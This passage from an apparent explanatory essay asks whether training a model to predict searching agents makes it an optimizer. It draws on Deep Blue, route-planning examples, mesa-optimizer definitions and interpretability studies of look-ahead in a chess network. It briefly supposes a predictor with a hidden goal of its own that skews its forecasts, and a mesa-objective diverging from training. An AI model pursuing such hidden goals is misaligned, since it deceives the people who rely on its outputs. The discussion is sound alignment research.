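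Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who worked day and night and spent one minute on each position would take about 68,000 years to predict one move. So the proof holds for a person with a human lifespan and no computer, but not for a person who has a copy of the program and a fast enough machine.

Yampolskiy grants that people can still do better than random guessing, but his conclusion that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever doesn't follow. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which move it would make, but they knew the move would be legal because the program only considered legal moves. Similarly, the colleague in the loading bay can require every route to stay in the county without being able to name any of the routes. Other safety requirements may be harder to enforce.

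### Copying the agent instead of searching

A predictor that knows something about an agent's method may not have to search for the best answer, and searching for it can make the prediction worse. Suppose a van has three deliveries on one straight road. Ash Cottage is 2 kilometres east of the depot, Birch House is 3 kilometres west and Cedar Farm is 8 kilometres east. The planner wants a short route and always sends the van to the nearest address it hasn't visited. The van goes first to Ash Cottage, then back to Birch House (5 kilometres away, against 6 for Cedar Farm), then to Cedar Farm and home, for a total of 2 + 5 + 11 + 8 = 26 kilometres.

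There are six possible orders. Four of them tie for the shortest, at 22 kilometres, and the planner's order isn't one of them. A predictor that searched for the shortest route would therefore always be wrong about this planner. Copying the planner's rule would always give the right prediction, because it reproduces the planner's mistake. With 20 addresses, the rule requires looking at only 210 distances.

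The predictor has to find out which rule the planner follows. Yudkowsky considers this the hard part, since working out exactly who is speaking may take more thought than the speaker needed to choose the next word. In his example, a person makes up nonsense words, and a mind that has read the person's whole social media history can assign a 20% probability to the next one. Kulveit answered that such a mind is so far beyond anything realistic that the example misleads our intuition.

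When the possible methods are few, this uncertainty can add only a limited amount to the predictor's loss. Suppose the planner follows one of 1,000 rules. A predictor can give each rule a probability of 1/1,000, run all of them, and average their forecasts, weighting each rule by how well it has done so far. The average gives the planner's choices at least a thousandth of the probability that the right rule gives them. So however many routes the planner chooses, the predictor's total loss is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, more than if it had known the rule from the start. The predictor has to run up to 1,000 programs, although each new route eliminates some of them.

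### Confident of the result, unsure of the moves

A predictor can also forecast the outcome without forecasting each action. As we become more confident that a chess program is strong, we become more confident that it will win, but less sure of its next move. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself.

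Suppose Deep Blue plays an amateur. An observer gives it a 95% chance of winning but has no idea which of about 30 legal moves it will choose on each turn. If it wins, her log loss on the result is 0.07 bits. If the game lasts 40 moves, her loss on Deep Blue's moves is 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits.

If Deep Blue were replaced by a player that drew each move at random from the observer's probabilities, her forecasts of individual moves and her loss on them would stay the same, but she would expect the amateur to win. She is confident that Deep Blue will win because she knows it chooses its moves to win, and her probabilities for individual moves don't contain that knowledge.

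A little chess knowledge makes Deep Blue's moves much easier to predict. If a predictor could always narrow them down to three plausible ones, its loss would fall from 196 bits to about 63. That is two-thirds of the improvement a perfect predictor would make, and it doesn't require searching as Deep Blue does. Training can lower a model's loss a long way by teaching it judgements like these, which take little computation. Only the last part of the improvement needs anything close to the agent's own search.

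Forecasts of large-scale outcomes also work for systems without goals. Yampolskiy describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on *cellular automata*, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. For some of them, the only known way to find the state of every cell is to run the rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale pattern with simpler rules.

### The agents have limited computers too

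The claim that a predictor must search overlooks that the agents it predicts had to manage with limited computation. Suppose a planner found a route in one morning. Then anyone with the planner's method can find the same route with the same amount of computation. If the map was too hard, the planner didn't solve it either, and the document says something like "no route found", which takes no route-finding to predict. (To know when the planner gives up, the predictor may have to imitate the attempt, but only for as long as the attempt lasted.)

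Even when a problem is NP-hard, a predictor that can copy an agent doesn't need to do more work than the agent did. As shown earlier, the fastest perfect predictor takes at least as long as the fastest solver and at most as long as the agent. This seriously weakens the argument that prediction leads to optimization. To predict answers that people found by searching, a model doesn't need to search better than they do.

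An exception is a text whose writer started with the answer, as with the primes or the hash. Writing it takes very little work, but predicting it may take an enormous amount. Such a text is hard to predict because of the order in which the writer put things on the page, not because an agent searched for something.

A more practical exception concerns time. A mathematician may spend three years on a proof, while a model given the theorem has only a fraction of a second before it must predict the proof's first word. To predict the proof well, the model would need a much faster method than the mathematician's. Such a method may exist if the mathematician wasted most of the three years, but if the mathematician's method was already close to the fastest possible, there isn't one, and the model's predictions have to remain uncertain.

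Having less time than the people it predicts could push a model beyond human methods, because the model gains from every shortcut they missed. It also makes a long search within one prediction impossible. The model can use only stored knowledge, quick rules, and perhaps a short search, and training favors whichever mixture lowers the loss most for the computation available.

Agents also know things that the problem doesn't mention. If the planner heard on the radio that a bridge was closed, the predictor can't search the map to find out why the van took a longer route. Yudkowsky's examples include news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, where the missing facts are about the world. A model can only assign sensible probabilities to those facts.

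### Whose goal does the search serve?

If a predictor does end up searching, it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense when it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. This definition depends on how a system works inside, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything.

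Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches possible weights for ones with low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*. If training finds a model that is also an optimizer, they call that model a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Nothing guarantees that the mesa-objective matches the training objective.

Searching on behalf of a predicted agent, being an optimizer, and having a goal of one's own are easy to confuse. Suppose the colleague works out the planner's next route by comparing possible routes herself. She is searching on the planner's behalf, using the planner's objective of a short distance. If a new planner prefers quiet roads, she compares routes by traffic instead.

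By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the forecaster's procedure is an optimizer while it runs, because it searches for routes that score well. A routing program is also an optimizer in this sense, though it has no stake in where the van goes. The forecaster may have a different goal of her own, such as going home early, that her forecasts would not reveal. That goal would affect her forecasts if she began to skew them so that the planner would send the van past her house.

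If a language model had the same objective whoever it was predicting, and that objective made its predictions less accurate, this would be evidence that the model had a goal of its own. When a model predicts a chess game, by contrast, any search it does for White's move has the opposite objective from any search it does for Black's. Because the objective changes with every move, it belongs to the players the text describes. The definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model that takes an objective from the text also represents that objective while it searches.

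A comment under Yudkowsky's post draws a similar distinction from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The laws of physics determine how rocks behave and how people with different goals behave, but the laws don't have any of those goals. In the same way, janus argues, a model that predicts text can produce many different characters without being any of them.

The same comment quotes Cleo Nardo, who distinguishes the network that gives next-token probabilities from the process of writing a whole text with it. Nardo thinks the network alone is unlikely to be an agent, and the process more likely to be one.

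The distinction makes little difference to an opponent, because a predictor that plays Deep Blue's moves is just as hard to beat whether or not it has its own goal of winning. It matters when the text no longer describes a player who wants to win. A predictor that was searching for winning moves only to predict that player would stop, but a system with its own goal of winning might continue.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

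Chess offers a direct test of whether training a network to predict a searcher makes the network search. Leela Chess Zero learns from games in which a search program explores continuations for each move, using a network to suggest moves and estimate who will win. The search returns more often to promising moves, then plays the one it visited most. Training adjusts the part of the network that suggests moves, its *policy network*, to predict each move's share of the visits. If the search spends 600 of 800 visits on a knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 75%.

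The policy network predicts an agent that searches ahead. It can't copy the agent's procedure, because the search may run the whole network hundreds of times for one move, and the policy network has to predict the result in a single run.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a version of this network with 15 layers and 109 million weights in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line of play. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since these may not require looking ahead, and puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500.

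In one example, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network chooses the knight's move because of what follows, it should store information about h4 before it decides.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added. The network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy one square's numbers in one layer from the altered run into the original one. If this makes the network much less likely to choose the right move, that square held information the network was using.

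In the tenth layer, changing the square where the third move lands reduced the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the square where the first move lands and the square that had already been altered, the most important square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent on average to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A planner reasons in the same direction, from later consequences to the present choice. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. They also trained a simple formula to read the third move from the network's internal numbers,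 and it was right 92% of the time.

The formula's success alone would show only that the network contains the information. The patching results are better evidence that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, since they chose puzzles where it probably would. Their results are also weaker for puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares. In 83% of their puzzles, both moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

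Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also processes several lines of play rather than one. How far it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position.

Other researchers have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. So training can produce some internal search, at least in games. But most of these networks learned by playing, and it is harder to say what happens inside a model that learns from ordinary text.

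### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same Leela network gets wrong. They found a way to tell which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. Playing strength rises very unevenly with depth. On their scale, the network's rating is 993 after the sixth layer and only 1,117 after the twelfth, and the last three layers raise it to 2,268.

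In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in some middle layer but ranked another move above it in the final output. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. They selected 8,648 of them with the same filters that Jenner and colleagues had used, which keep only puzzles where the network strongly favours the right continuation after the right first move. About 46% end in checkmate, and in roughly half of those, a single step of reliable look-ahead would have been enough to find the right move.

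When the researchers repeated the patching and the other tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found signs of look-ahead there too, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A preference for safe play seems to override this look-ahead. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the right line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. Later layers gave more weight to features such as king safety. When the researchers altered the network's internal numbers to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

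Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the network's training target caused the error. It didn't, because the search that the network is trained to predict would have spent almost all its visits on the right move. The network mispredicted the search even though its own look-ahead had found the answer. Safe moves are usually good, so preferring them lowers the loss on most positions, and training can keep that preference even where it overrides a correct calculation.

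This makes it doubtful that the policy network is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one. It represents future moves and compares several lines, which resembles a search. But their definition also requires an explicit objective that the search tries to score well on, and there is less evidence for that. The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A simple program that ran the network on both positions and picked the one with the better estimate would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes.
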